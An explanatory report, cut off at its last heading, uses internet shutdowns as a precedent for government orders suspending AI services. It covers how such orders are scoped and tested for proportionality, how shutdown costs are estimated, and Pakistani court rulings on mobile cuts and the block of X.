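# Internet shutdowns as a precedent for emergency suspension of AI services: costs, who bears them, and the scope of orders

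## What internet shutdown orders and AI suspension orders do

An internet shutdown is a government-ordered disruption of internet access or particular online services for a place, a population or a period. Governments tend to order shutdowns during protests, elections and armed conflicts, and some order them to stop cheating in school exams. Access Now (2026), a digital-rights group that tracks shutdowns internationally with a coalition of partners, counted 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023.

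An AI suspension order is a binding government order to stop or restrict an AI model or service that is already in use. Such orders are newer and much rarer than internet shutdown orders. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, and because Anthropic could not check nationality at scale, everyone lost access (*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, Small Wars Journal, 2026).

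### From the ministry to the network

Shutdowns take three main forms. In a blackout, operators cut all internet access, or all mobile internet access, in an area. A mobile-only cut counts as a blackout because it leaves most people offline in countries where only the affluent can afford a fixed line, as *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), points out. A service block cuts access to one named service and leaves the rest of the internet working. *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025), from Schneier on Security, gives the example of Brazil blocking X in 2024. Throttling slows a connection or a service until it is barely usable.

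Definitions of a shutdown differ in scope. *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022), a technical guide for Access Now, reserves the word "shutdown" for interference with tools that people use to communicate with each other. Under that definition, blocking WhatsApp is a shutdown and blocking Wikipedia is censorship. Blocking ChatGPT would presumably count as censorship too, so the tallies above may not include blocks of chatbots.

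Governments rarely cut connections themselves. Telecom operators run the networks, and governments have power over them through their licences. The standard licence from India's Department of Telecommunications (2023), for instance, commits the operator to comply with every term "without any deviation or reservations of any kind". A shutdown is quick where there are few operators. EFF's *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (2026) reports that Egypt's 2011 blackout, an early example, took only a small number of directives to licensed providers.

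On 13 January 2026, two days before a general election, Uganda's telecom regulator directed all licensed operators to suspend public internet access from six that evening, on the recommendation of a government security committee. BusinessTimes Ug's *Temporary Suspension of Public Internet Access and Selected Mobile Services* (2026) sets out the terms. The directive applied to every kind of connection, including satellite, but exempted a closed list of systems, among them those of the national referral hospitals, cash machines, tax payments, power and water control, and the electoral commission's result networks. Operators who disobeyed risked fines and the suspension of their licences. Any operator unable to carry out the instructions as written had to shut down its entire internet infrastructure. The measures would hold until further notice, according to TechCabal's *Uganda orders nationwide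 internet shutdown ahead of polls* (2026).

The instruction to operators who could not comply precisely is important because crude equipment turns a partial order into a total one. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for much the same reason. The company had no way to separate the people named in the order from everyone else.

Operators have little room to refuse shutdown orders, and some cannot tell their customers about them. Companies have reported threats against their staff and infrastructure, according to OHCHR. *Mandated service restriction orders (network shutdowns)*, published by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, adds that in some cases an operator would risk criminal sanctions or losing its licence just for disclosing that it had received an order.

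What an operator does next depends on its equipment and on how much the government wants to cut:

- It can switch off mobile data and leave voice calls and fixed lines running. This suits a government that wants to stop people posting pictures of unrest from their phones.
- It can withdraw routes. Networks continually announce to one another which internet addresses they can reach, and an operator that withdraws its announcements, or discards all traffic for those addresses, disappears from the internet. During a coup attempt in January 2019 about three quarters of Gabon's address space vanished in a shutdown that lasted 28 hours, as Björksten records.
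- It can falsify names. A directory called the Domain Name System turns a name such as whatsapp.com into a numerical address, and the operator's directory servers can return a wrong address or one where nothing exists.
- It can filter traffic, using devices that check where each request is going and drop the forbidden ones. Users can often get round this with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the destination.
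- It can throttle, for instance by pushing phones from 4G down to 2G, which the Internet Society puts at well under one megabit per second.

Two operators may implement the same order differently, and errors can cross borders. In 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by changing its routes. The false routes spread to the rest of the internet, and YouTube went down worldwide for hours.

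### From a model's servers to its users

A hosted AI model has a shorter chain. Its core is a file of billions of numbers, called weights. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run a copy, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The developer keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents. People send questions through a website or app, while other firms' software sends them through an application programming interface (API), a channel for programs to exchange data with the model. The servers check that the request comes from a valid account, run the model and return the answer. Large cloud companies also resell access to some models through their own interfaces, so a bank may use a model every day without an account with the company that built it.

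A suspension order would therefore normally go to the developer, and would also have to bind the resellers to reach their customers. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a given means of stopping a system, and cautions that this may not be the developer. The developer has the most precise controls. It can close an account, disable one function, refuse requests from one country or take the model off its servers. A government with no power over the developer or the resellers can still order its own telecom operators to block the website. This is an ordinary service block, in which people in the country lose the service unless they have a VPN, people elsewhere keep it, and the model continues to run.

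Models whose weights anyone may download are harder to stop, because copies run on machines that the developer does not control.

Here, "kill switch" means only the technical ability to stop an AI system quickly, though the phrase often also covers the legal power to order the stop. A company may be able to halt its model in minutes even if no official can order it to, and officials may have legal power over a system that nobody knows how to halt. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, deals with both the ability and the power. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown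 or shutdown.

Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that a global one would be almost impossible.

### Four dimensions of scope

The scope of an order is what it covers: which service or function, which users, which place, and for how long. GSMA urges governments to keep shutdown orders small in these same respects. (Björksten uses "scope" for the services alone and "scale" for the number of people affected.)

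A telecom order can block anything from one app to nearly all traffic, as in Uganda. An AI order might suspend one tool, such as the ability to run computer code, or the whole model.

The technologies differ most in which users an order can target. A cell tower serves whoever is near it, so a shutdown mostly targets people by location. An AI company has accounts, so it should be able to target users more precisely, but only by traits it has recorded or can check.

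An internet shutdown order can cover an area as small as that around one cell tower. An AI company can estimate a user's location from their IP address or billing details, but a VPN hides the user's real IP address.

Duration is the part of an order's scope most likely to grow after the order is issued. GSMA wants every order to include an end date. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) found that short-term disruptions were turning into longer-term controls in many countries. Uganda is again an example. Its ban on Facebook grew out of earlier shutdowns, including the one at the 2021 election, and was still in force in January 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026).

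### The proportionality test

Proportionality is the legal test for deciding whether a restriction of this kind is acceptable. In international law it comes mainly from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. The covenant allows restrictions only if they have a basis in law and are necessary for certain aims, such as national security or public order. Courts commonly break the test into four steps:

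1. Aim: the restriction must serve a legitimate purpose.
2. Suitability: it must be able to achieve that purpose.
3. Necessity: it must go no further than the purpose requires.
4. Balance: it must not cost more than it gains.

The burden of proving that a shutdown is justified falls on the government, not on the people who lose service. OHCHR concludes that blanket shutdowns can never be justified, and that a targeted one may be acceptable only in the most exceptional circumstances, as a last resort. It also wants a court or another independent body to authorise each order beforehand. Governments can usually name an aim. Of 931 shutdowns that civil society groups recorded between 2016 and 2021, officials cited public safety for 189 and national security for 150. It is less clear that shutdowns achieve these aims. Violence spiked after many of the recorded ones, although that pattern alone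 cannot establish what would have happened with the network on.

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a chatbot with 2 million accounts in one country. The chatbot answers questions and translates. It also has an agent function, used by 50,000 accounts, that lets it run programs and log in to other computers for the user. The interior ministry discovers that 300 of these accounts are using the agent function to break into hospital systems, and it orders the company to stop serving the country. The table compares that order with a narrower one.

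| Dimension | Order as issued | Narrower order |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The entire chatbot | The agent function |
| Users | All 2 million accounts | The 50,000 accounts that use the agent function |
| Place | The whole country | The whole country |
| Duration | Until further notice | Seven days, renewable on fresh evidence |

Protecting hospitals is a legitimate aim, so both orders pass that test. Suitability depends on the fallback, the next-best service that users can turn to. If a rival's chatbot can do the same things, the attackers may move to it, as huge numbers of Brazilians moved to Viber and similar apps when their country blocked WhatsApp in 2016. The same fallback would spare honest users most of their loss, so a good fallback makes an order both less harmful and less useful.

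If there is no good fallback, the order as issued fails on necessity, because the narrower one stops the same 300 accounts. It also does badly on balance, because it takes the service from 1,999,700 accounts that have attacked nobody, or about 6,700 for every attacker. This loss to people and firms who have nothing to do with the danger is the collateral cost of the order. Under the narrower order, 49,700 innocent accounts lose one function for a week, about 166 for every attacker, and serious harm to hospitals could plausibly outweigh that.

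The ministry in this story knows a great deal, but on the first morning it might know only that the chatbot is breaking into hospitals, not which function or accounts are involved. A complete stop for 48 hours could then pass the necessity step, since no smaller order would reliably work. A complete stop until further notice would still fail, because a government can always write in an end date, even when the company's engineers may be unable to separate one function or group of users from another.

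### Why people compare the two

Both kinds of order compel a few private companies to act, and both cut off service to many people who have done nothing wrong. Shutdowns have a long record of orders, costs and court cases, which AI suspension still lacks. The two also share the term "kill switch". eWeek's *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt's Web 'Kill Switch'* reported that, after Egypt's blackout, American senators had to defend a cybersecurity bill against the charge that it would create an internet "kill switch". Critics objected that companies could appeal an emergency order to the Secretary of Homeland Security but not to a court. The AI Kill Switch Act would give its power to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

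Internet shutdowns are an imperfect precedent for AI suspension orders because many shutdowns target communication between people, and governments have often used them against their opponents. An AI order may instead concern a system that is itself doing damage, in which case a product recall may be a closer comparison. Feldgoise and colleagues start from the emergency systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous.

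The record of internet shutdowns is most useful on two questions. Can an AI suspension order be narrow enough to be proportionate, given what companies can separate in practice? Do the losses from an order restrain the officials who issue it if other people bear most of them?

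## How the cost of a shutdown is calculated

Losses can restrain officials only if someone knows roughly how large they are, and published estimates differ widely. A commonly used calculator puts the cost of one day without internet in India at $1.43 billion. *Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024) puts it at $68 million, a 21-fold difference.

Most of that gap comes from the difference in method. The calculator multiplies India's output by assumed shares, while Tagat and colleagues compared countries statistically. A few economists have instead studied what people did on the day the network went down.

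### Multiplying shares of GDP

Most of the cost figures in news reports are accounting estimates. Someone takes a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what it produces in a year, and multiplies it by assumed shares and a duration, without observing what changed. The usual starting point is a formula that West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, published for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group. For a national blackout it runs:

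> direct loss = annual GDP × (days ÷ 365) × digital share of GDP
>
> total loss = direct loss + 1.54 × direct loss

The digital share is the part of GDP that comes from the internet economy. The 1.54 is a multiplier for knock-on losses elsewhere.

West's example is a week without internet in the United States. GDP was $18.438 trillion, and an industry group put the digital share at 6%, or about $1.1 trillion a year. Seven days of that is $21.2 billion. The multiplier adds $32.7 billion, for a total of $53.9 billion, close to West's published figure of $54.1 billion.

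Other kinds of shutdown need extra terms.

| Input | West's source | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP | World Bank figures for 2014 | All shutdowns |
| Duration | News stories and lists kept by non-profits | All shutdowns |
| Digital share | Boston Consulting Group projections for 2016: 5.6% in India, 2.4% in Brazil, 4.9% on average in developing countries | Full and mobile-only blackouts |
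| Share of population affected | Population of the area cut off | Regional shutdowns |
| Share of people with mobile subscriptions | World Bank | Mobile-only blackouts |
| Value of free apps, 0.23% of GDP | A study of American users in 2013 | Service blocks, in place of the digital share |
| Multiplier, 1.54 | A 2009 study of internet jobs | All shutdowns |

The formula sets the loss as a share of output before anyone looks at a particular shutdown. It always puts the loss from a national blackout in the United States at 6% × 2.54, or about 15% of output for as long as the blackout lasts. An estimate from the same month by the consultancy Deloitte, in work that Facebook paid for, was far lower. It put the loss in an average highly connected country at 1.9% of daily GDP or more, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*.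 West cites an OECD estimate that Egypt's 2011 blackout would have taken 3 to 4% of GDP if it had lasted a full year.

The estimate depends heavily on the digital share, and economists disagree about what to include in it. In a footnote, West lists 2011 figures from the consultancy McKinsey, which put India's share at 3.2% and Britain's at 5.4%, while Boston Consulting Group projected 12.4% for Britain. With McKinsey's figure, the estimated cost of every Indian shutdown would be 43% lower. The multiplier is even less reliable. It originally measured jobs, with each internet job supporting about 1.54 others, but West applies it to output, which assumes that everyone in those other jobs stops producing as soon as the connection drops.

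An order's scope barely affects the calculated cost of a service block. The 0.23% is the estimated combined value of Google, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, WhatsApp, Wikipedia and similar services, yet West applies all of it when a country blocks only one. Morocco blocked only the calling function of apps such as Skype and WhatsApp in 2016, and the formula still produced an estimated loss of $320 million over 182 days. Service blocks accounted for $1.04 billion of West's $2.4 billion world total, more than any other kind of shutdown. Some of that $1.04 billion was probably transferred rather than lost. Saudi Arabia restricted calling and messaging apps because they were taking revenue from its telecom companies, and the formula has no term for the revenue those companies regained.

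Anyone estimating the cost of an AI suspension order this way would have to decide what share of GDP to attribute to the model and how much of that share the fallback would replace.

West calls the total conservative because it leaves out lost tax revenue, lower worker productivity and damaged business confidence. The point about confidence is fair. Lost tax revenue is a weaker example, since taxes come out of the income that GDP already measures. The government bears part of the loss, but adding its share to the total would count the same money twice.

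In 2017 CIPESA, an African internet policy organisation, published a variant for sub-Saharan Africa. Advocacy Assembly's *Measuring the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*, a guide for campaigners and journalists, describes its three steps:

1. Multiply the internet sector's contribution to GDP by the duration. For a service block, include only that service's contribution to the internet economy.
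2. Add indirect costs, such as damage to businesses that operate offline, lost efficiency and weaker investor confidence.
3. Add a "disruption markup" to the country's cost of capital, on the assumption that investors demand a higher return from a country that cuts its internet.

CIPESA's first step handles scope better than West's formula does. Quartz's *Internet shutdowns are increasingly taking a toll on Africa's economies* notes that the framework also tries to include informal businesses. These matter in the region because, as CIPIT's *Intentional Internet Disruptions in Africa* (2023) explains, income in the shadow economy escapes official observation, so a loss calculated as a share of recorded GDP leaves it out. But little evidence exists for steps 2 and 3, so CIPESA had to use estimates for them. The Register's *Cost of Africa's internet shutdowns?* (2017) puts the result at $237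 million over 236 days of disruption, or about $1 million a day. CIPESA's *Report Launch* (2017) also claims that the losses continue long after access returns.

Most people come across these formulas through the Cost of Shutdown Tool, or COST, a website where anyone can pick a country, a type of shutdown and a duration and get a dollar figure. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet outages, launched it with the Internet Society in December 2018 to aid "data-driven advocacy". COST applies CIPESA's method in sub-Saharan Africa and West's elsewhere. According to NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, the last listed update, in November 2021, added economic data for 2020. NetBlocks also raised the older inputs by a flat yearly percentage, 10% for the digital shares of G20 countries and 20% for CIPESA's figures. If the 20% compounds, CIPESA's 2017 inputs had doubled by the time of the update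 without any new measurement. NetBlocks calls the results "rough estimates".

### Top10VPN's yearly totals

The totals that newspapers quote each January, such as the estimate of $1.62 billion for Pakistan in 2024, come from Top10VPN, a site that reviews VPNs. The site has a commercial interest in the subject, and its report *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* advises readers to install a VPN before a shutdown begins. This does not prove that the numbers are biased, but the site had to make many choices in producing them.

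Top10VPN uses outage monitors to determine where each shutdown happened and how long it lasted, then estimates its cost with the COST tool. The tool handles only whole countries, so Top10VPN scales the cost of a regional shutdown by the region's share of national output. When only some operators are down, it scales the cost by their market share. For a social media block, it counts every internet user in the area, whether or not they used the platform. It counts the hours of overlapping shutdowns separately, so a country's annual total can exceed the 8,760 hours in a year.

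The calculated cost is proportional to the length of the shutdown. Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* quotes Top10VPN's head of research on Uganda's January 2026 blackout, which lasted 101 hours at a cost of $3.8 million a day. Over 4.2 days, that comes to $16 million. An hour at midnight adds as much to the total as an hour at noon. The calculation also ignores the exemptions for cash machines and tax payments in Uganda's directive, unless the daily rate already accounts for them.

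Top10VPN stops counting the cost of a social media block after 365 days, when it begins to treat the block as permanent censorship and assumes that the economic impact fades as users move to other platforms. The reasoning is sensible, but the method counts the full cost for day 365 and none for day 366. People start moving much sooner, as Brazilians did when they left WhatsApp for Viber. The estimate is therefore probably too high for the early months of a long block, and it leaves out any loss that remains after a year.

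Top10VPN also revises its past totals. It first put the shutdowns of 2024 at 88,788 hours, the figure in TechRadar's *Government-imposed internet shutdowns cost over $7 billion in 2024*. It now gives 70,451 hours, a fifth fewer, but the cost is still $7.69 billion. For 2023, the hours fell by a quarter, from 79,238 to 58,807, while the cost rose slightly, from $9.01 billion to $9.13 billion. The 70% rise in disruption hours that Top10VPN reports for 2025 depends on the revised 2024 figure. Against the original figure, the rise is 35%.

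### Comparing countries with NetLoss

Governments cut the internet during riots and coups, which harm the economy even without a shutdown. A simple comparison of years with and without shutdowns would therefore include that harm in the cost of the shutdown.

The Internet Society's own calculator, NetLoss, tries to get round this with a technique called instrumental variables. The researcher looks for something that makes a shutdown more or less likely but has no other effect on the economy. This is the instrument, and the idea is to use only the variation in shutdowns that it predicts. The Internet Society (2025) names two instruments, elections and previous shutdowns, and estimates the cost in two stages:

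1. Predict how many days of shutdown a country will have, from whether it held an election that month, whether it had a shutdown in the previous 12 months, and what kinds of conflict it experienced.
2. Relate the country's GDP to those predicted days, while holding constant its inflation, age structure, education, urbanisation and any fixed differences between countries.

The second stage produces a coefficient for the effect of one day of shutdown. The calculator turns it into money like this:

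> loss = coefficient × 100 × GDP per day × days × type share

The Internet Society gives the example of a ten-day total shutdown in India in 2021. The coefficient is −0.0000085. India's GDP, adjusted for local prices, was $10.19 trillion, or $27.9 billion a day. The type share is 35%, the proportion of all shutdowns that year that were national or regional rather than blocks of particular services. The Internet Society puts the loss at $83,084,456.

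India produced about $279 billion in ten days, so the estimated loss is 0.03% of that output. West's formula, with its 5.6% digital share, would give a loss of 14% of that output, or nearly $40 billion.

A loss of 0.03% is hard to believe for a national shutdown in a country where people pay for groceries by phone. The figure is so low partly because the calculator puts national and regional shutdowns in a single category, so the typical shutdown day in the data may be a day in one province. If such a shutdown reached 2% of the population, a national loss of 0.085% (the example's figure before the type share) would mean the affected area lost about 4% of its output. Applying that coefficient to a nationwide shutdown then gives a figure that is much too low.

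The type share is stranger because it multiplies the cost of a shutdown by how common that type of shutdown was in the same year, which has nothing to do with how much harm this one did. If every shutdown in 2021 had been national or regional, the same ten days in India would have cost $237 million. The calculator recognises only two types, so the other 65% must have been service blocks. A ten-day block of one app would therefore cost $154 million, nearly twice as much as cutting off the whole country. A type share might make sense for dividing a year's total loss among kinds of shutdown, but it makes little sense for estimating the cost of a single order, because it can assign a higher cost to a narrower shutdown.

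The scaling is also puzzling. The description of the second stage suggests that the coefficient measures the effect of a one-day shutdown on annual GDP. If so, the formula should multiply annual GDP by the coefficient, without the factor of 100 or the division by 365, which would give a cost of about $303 million.

The instruments, elections and past shutdowns, work only if they affect the economy solely through new shutdowns. For elections, Tagat and colleagues, whose article sets out the research behind NetLoss, cite evidence that growth and employment in OECD countries do not follow the electoral calendar. But most OECD members are rich democracies, while countries with shutdowns have an average GDP per person of about $7,500, against $23,300 for countries without. Where an election may bring violence or a change of regime, investors could easily hold off until it is over, whatever happens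 to the internet.

Elections are also a weak predictor of whether a shutdown will happen. In the article's first-stage results, an election month raises the probability by half a percentage point, with a margin of error several times larger, while a previous shutdown raises it by 46 points. Shutdowns in election months do tend to be shorter, which matters for the cost per day.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on past shutdowns, which are a poor instrument. A country that cut its internet last year may still be short of investment this year because of it. CIPESA describes this kind of lasting damage, and if CIPESA is right, the assumption that past shutdowns don't directly affect today's economy fails. NetLoss also uses conflict to predict shutdowns in the first stage but does not hold it constant in the second, so it counts some of the harm from riots as harm from shutdowns. Both faults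 probably raise the estimated loss, the opposite of the regional data's effect.

Tagat and colleagues describe their country-by-country figures as "in no way causal". When they added COVID-19 cases to the model, the effect of shutdowns on GDP per person was no longer statistically significant, and two alternative methods gave negative effects too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The article also gives conflicting figures for the cost of a one-day shutdown in India, $68 million in the text and $8 billion in an appendix table. The larger figure is well above the COST figure, which Tagat and colleagues suspect is too high.

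### One day in Rajasthan

*Free Discontinuity Regression* (Gunsilius and Van Dijcke, 2025) measures how far commercial activity fell in one Indian state on one day. On Sunday 26 September 2021, officials in Rajasthan cut mobile internet from 6 am to 6 pm to stop cheating in a recruitment exam for teachers. The cut affected an estimated 25 million people. Fewer than 4% of India's internet subscribers had a wired connection to fall back on.

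Many phone apps record a device's location and pass it to data companies. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke obtained 126 million of these records, or pings, from 3.8 million devices in and around Rajasthan. The shutdown did not affect satellite positioning, and some apps store locations and send them later, so the data included some of the places people had been while they were offline.

The study first divided the region into squares of 5 by 5 kilometres and compared each square's pings during the shutdown with its average for the same hours on the three previous Sundays. To measure economic activity, it used only pings within 150 metres of about 108,000 shops, businesses and industrial sites, and larger squares of 40 by 40 kilometres.

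There was no reliable map of the shutdown, because only some districts announced it and the telecom networks did not follow district lines. The two economists estimated the boundary from the data instead. Their method fits a surface to the data that can slope gently or jump suddenly. It penalises distance from the data, roughness between the jumps, and the total length of the jump lines. The penalty on length keeps the method from drawing a border around every noisy square. The line it found ran along the state border, except around a pocket in the northwest that had stayed online. The height of the jump at the line is the estimated effect of the shutdown.

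Activity near shops and businesses was about 35% lower on the offline side in the east. In the west it was 60% lower, but the data there are sparse and Gunsilius and Van Dijcke consider the estimate less reliable. To estimate the loss in economic output, they multiplied the 35% by 0.7, the lowest correlation between mobility and GDP they found in earlier research, and got 25%. This step is weak because a correlation of 0.7 means only that two things tend to move together, not that a 10% fall in one comes with a 7% fall in the other.

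The 35% is more reliable, and it is larger than the roughly 16% that the economists attribute to earlier estimates. They suggest that those estimates missed businesses that are not digital themselves but depend on digital services. A market stall, for example, loses sales when customers cannot pay by phone. Internews' *The Price of Disruption* (2024) also found from survey evidence that disrupted payments are a significant problem during shutdowns. In Jaipur, the state capital, 80,000 shops reportedly closed for the day.

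The exam complicates the comparison because, like the shutdown, it affected places on only one side of the state border. It drew hundreds of thousands of candidates within Rajasthan, and some of the fall could come from people travelling to test centres or staying off crowded roads. The area in the northwest that still had internet allows a partial check, since it presumably had candidates too, but it is towards the side of the state with the least data.

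The study's 25% figure is based on visits to commercial places in one state over twelve hours on a Sunday, so multiplying it by India's GDP would not give the cost of a shutdown. The study provides little evidence about farms, power stations or government offices. Even if India's whole output fell by 25% for a day, the loss would be only 0.07% of a year's output.

Some of the missing activity may also have happened at another time or in another place. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke tested for both. Near the border, 2.7% of devices crossed into a neighbouring state during the shutdown, compared with 3.6% on earlier Sundays, so people were not leaving Rajasthan to shop. Activity did not rebound on the Monday. But several districts had announced the shutdown days ahead, so families could have shopped on the Saturday, or they could have waited until the next weekend.

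### What the methods leave out

Timing explains part of the gap between a fall of 25% and a loss of 0.03%. Someone who cannot buy a refrigerator on Sunday may buy it on Wednesday, which reduces Sunday's sales but not the year's GDP. A restaurant meal or a day labourer's wage is harder to recover. None of the three methods measures how much of the loss is permanent, which depends on the mix of postponed and cancelled activity.

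| What is left out | Accounting estimates | NetLoss | Rajasthan study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases that people make earlier or later | Too high | Little error, since a year's GDP includes most of them | Too high, if read as a lasting loss |
| VPNs and substitute apps | Too high for service blocks | Little error, since actual GDP already reflects them | No error, since a VPN needs a connection |
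| Investment that never comes | Too low in West's version, uncertain in CIPESA's | Too low, if the effect comes in later years | Too low |
| Harm without a price | Too low | Too low | Too low |

Accounting estimates probably overstate the cost of blocking a single service, at least as a loss of GDP. West's formula gives one app the value of many, and both it and Top10VPN's version assume that nobody uses a VPN or switches to a rival. The direction of the error is less clear for total blackouts, because users have few ways around them and the knock-on effects may be larger than the formula allows. The Rajasthan result is some evidence that the formula can underestimate losses on the day of a shutdown.

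The effect on investment is the largest unknown, because a company that quietly decides to build its call centre in another country leaves no record that a researcher could count. CIPESA assumes a loss and puts a figure on it. NetLoss also gives a figure for lost foreign investment, although Tagat and colleagues found that shutdowns had no statistically significant effect on foreign investment.

GDP also leaves out most of the value people get from free services. A video call between a migrant worker and their children is free, so losing it does not lower GDP. If a patient cannot message a doctor and takes a taxi to the hospital instead, the fare adds to GDP.

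## Pakistan's shutdowns, their cost and the court cases

For years, Pakistani officials have cut mobile service for a few hours at a time around religious processions, parades and protests. They act under a policy directive that the Ministry of Information Technology issued in December 2009. A law enforcement agency sends a written request to the regulator, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), naming the services, the area and the hours. The PTA then emails the operators.

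*Civil Appeals No. 977 & 978 of 2018* (Bandial, 2020), the Supreme Court's judgment on the practice, quotes several of these emails. One was an instruction to operators to close all mobile voice and data services from 6.30 am to 8 pm on 24 October 2015, the day of the Ashura processions, in an area that included the whole of Karachi. Another, for a military parade in March 2016, covered the area within 20 kilometres of a parade ground in Islamabad, which is more than 1,250 square kilometres. Operators sometimes had almost no warning. At 12.27 am on 28 March 2016, during a protest in the capital, the PTA asked them to block service within 10 kilometres of a central square by 12.30, until further notice. At 6.24 am it asked them to restore service by 7.

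The orders were short but broad, because they blocked phone calls as well as data. Blocking calls makes sense if officials fear a bomb set off by phone. But Tahir (2020), in *Supreme Court of Pakistan grants federal government the power to arbitrarily restrict*, points out that it also stops people from calling ambulances and the fire service.

### CM Pak v PTA

The mobile operator CM Pak challenged the orders of 28 March in the Islamabad High Court, and several citizens filed petitions of their own. The case turned on three provisions of the Pakistan Telecommunication (Re-organization) Act of 1996:

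- Section 54(3) lets the federal government suspend an operator's services for as long as it thinks necessary, once the president has proclaimed an emergency. The government may then compensate the operator.
- Section 54(2) gives the government "preference and priority" over operators in telecommunication systems during war, hostilities or internal aggression, or for the defence or security of Pakistan.
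- Section 8(2)(c) lets the government issue policy directives on "requirements of national security".

The president had proclaimed no emergency, so the government relied on sections 54(2) and 8(2)(c). The PTA's lawyer argued that the regulator suspended services only on the government's instructions, according to The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper.

Minallah (2018), in *FAO No. 42 of 2016*, held that neither the government nor the PTA could suspend mobile services on national security grounds except under section 54(3), because no other provision of the act confers a power to suspend. The 2009 policy directive was void to the extent that it allowed suspensions without an emergency, because a directive cannot contradict the act that authorises it. Section 54(2) did not justify the directive either, since it gives the government only priority over operators, and worries about public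 safety or an "untoward incident" do not amount to war or aggression.

The ruling was in effect for less than a month. Two other judges of the same court stayed it in March 2018, which let the government suspend service for that year's Pakistan Day parade, according to the Karachi newspaper Dawn.

In April 2020 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Justice Umar Ata Bandial reasoned that the two sections deal with different situations. Section 54(3) is for grave emergencies, in which the government may cut service over a wide area for a long time and may also suspend fundamental rights. Section 8(2)(c) allows action before a threat materialises, and suspensions under it are likely to be "event specific and localised". An emergency can run for 60 days before parliament has to approve it, and Bandial thought the short-lived threat around a parade or procession could not justify one.

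This is a reasonable practical point, since the government would otherwise have to proclaim an emergency just to switch off a few cell towers. But Minallah's reading fits the text better. Section 54(3) mentions suspending services and attaches a condition, while section 8(2)(c) authorises policy directives without mentioning suspension. Tahir, a barrister, adds that section 8(1) forbids directives inconsistent with the rest of the act, and that the constitution's definition of "security of Pakistan" excludes public safety as such.

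Neither court settled how broad a suspension order may be. CM Pak accepted that security could justify a suspension, but objected to the duration, area and range of services the orders covered, and to the lack of any set procedure or benchmark. Bandial asked only whether the PTA had acted reasonably and fairly, and answered by describing the dangers at processions, parades and protests. He did not discuss whether a radius of 3 kilometres would have protected the square as well as 10, or whether operators could have left voice calls running. In terms of the four-step proportionality test, the court checked the aim of the orders but largely skipped whether they were necessary.

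The reversal also left operators unable to claim compensation for routine suspensions, because the compensation clause applies only to suspensions under section 54(3). Bandial called CM Pak's lawsuit "pre-mature and vexatious" because the company had not first complained to the federal government.

### The election and the block of X

In May 2023 the arrest of Imran Khan, a former prime minister, set off riots, and the authorities cut mobile internet across the country for several days. They suspended mobile services again on 8 February 2024, the day of the general election. According to CW Pakistan, the lawyer for the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA) told the Sindh High Court in Karachi that two ministries had directed the election-day cut because of concerns about law and order.

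Nine days after the election, the interior ministry told the PTA to block X. The ministry did not announce this. Digital Rights Monitor's *PAKISTAN* (2024) recounts that users, journalists and activists learned only several weeks later who had given the order. The Standard reported that the ministry eventually told the court it had acted on intelligence agencies' reports, under 2021 rules on blocking unlawful content, and that the ban would last "till further orders".

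By July the ministry had expanded its explanation, saying that X had not registered in Pakistan or agreed to follow its laws, and had not complied with the PTA's requests, according to JURIST's *Pakistan tells Sindh High Court its ban on X was legitimate* (2024). This is a different aim from stopping dangerous posts, where a government may regard the harm to ordinary users as an unwanted side effect. When a government blocks a service to make a company obey, it uses the loss of those users to put pressure on the company.

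In February 2024 the Sindh High Court told the PTA to restore X, but only if there was "no lawful justification or reasonable grounds" for the block, according to The News' *PTA told to restore X if there are no reasonable grounds*. Most cities still lacked full access hours later, Dawn reported. In April, according to The News, the judges directed the ministry to withdraw its letter to the PTA because they saw no apparent justification for such a long ban, but X stayed blocked.

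In September one of the PTA's lawyers told the court that the ministry had withdrawn the letter. The court dismissed one of the petitions on that basis. The PTA then said it had given its lawyer wrong instructions and asked the judges to modify their order.

In the Lahore High Court in March 2025, Justice Ali Zia Bajwa said that officials could block posts against the state but could not shut down X, just as "you can prevent accidents, but you cannot ban vehicles", Dawn reported. The PTA's lawyer replied that the regulator could not be certain who owned a given account, and a government lawyer said that there was no formal agreement with X. They had a point about feasibility, because traffic to X is encrypted, so a Pakistani telecom operator can block the whole site but cannot remove one post. Only X could do that, and the government complained that X would not cooperate. This explains why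 the block covered the whole platform, but it does not explain why the block had no end date.

At the same hearing, the PTA's chairman admitted the regulator used VPNs to reach X, then apologised for the statement. He also said the PTA could not block VPNs because software companies depended on them. Officials could therefore keep using the service they had denied to the public, which weakens any argument that the inconvenience of a block will restrain the people who order it.

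In May 2025, during a four-day military conflict with India, the government unblocked X after nearly fifteen months. That November the Lahore High Court disposed of the petitions against the block and referred them to the law ministry to consider legislation. Its chief justice remarked that "the matter of X has been resolved". APP's *LHC refers petitions against ‘X’ ban to Law Ministry for legislation* reports no decision on whether the block was lawful, so the case sets no precedent that would constrain a future government from blocking a platform.

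### The slowdowns of 2024

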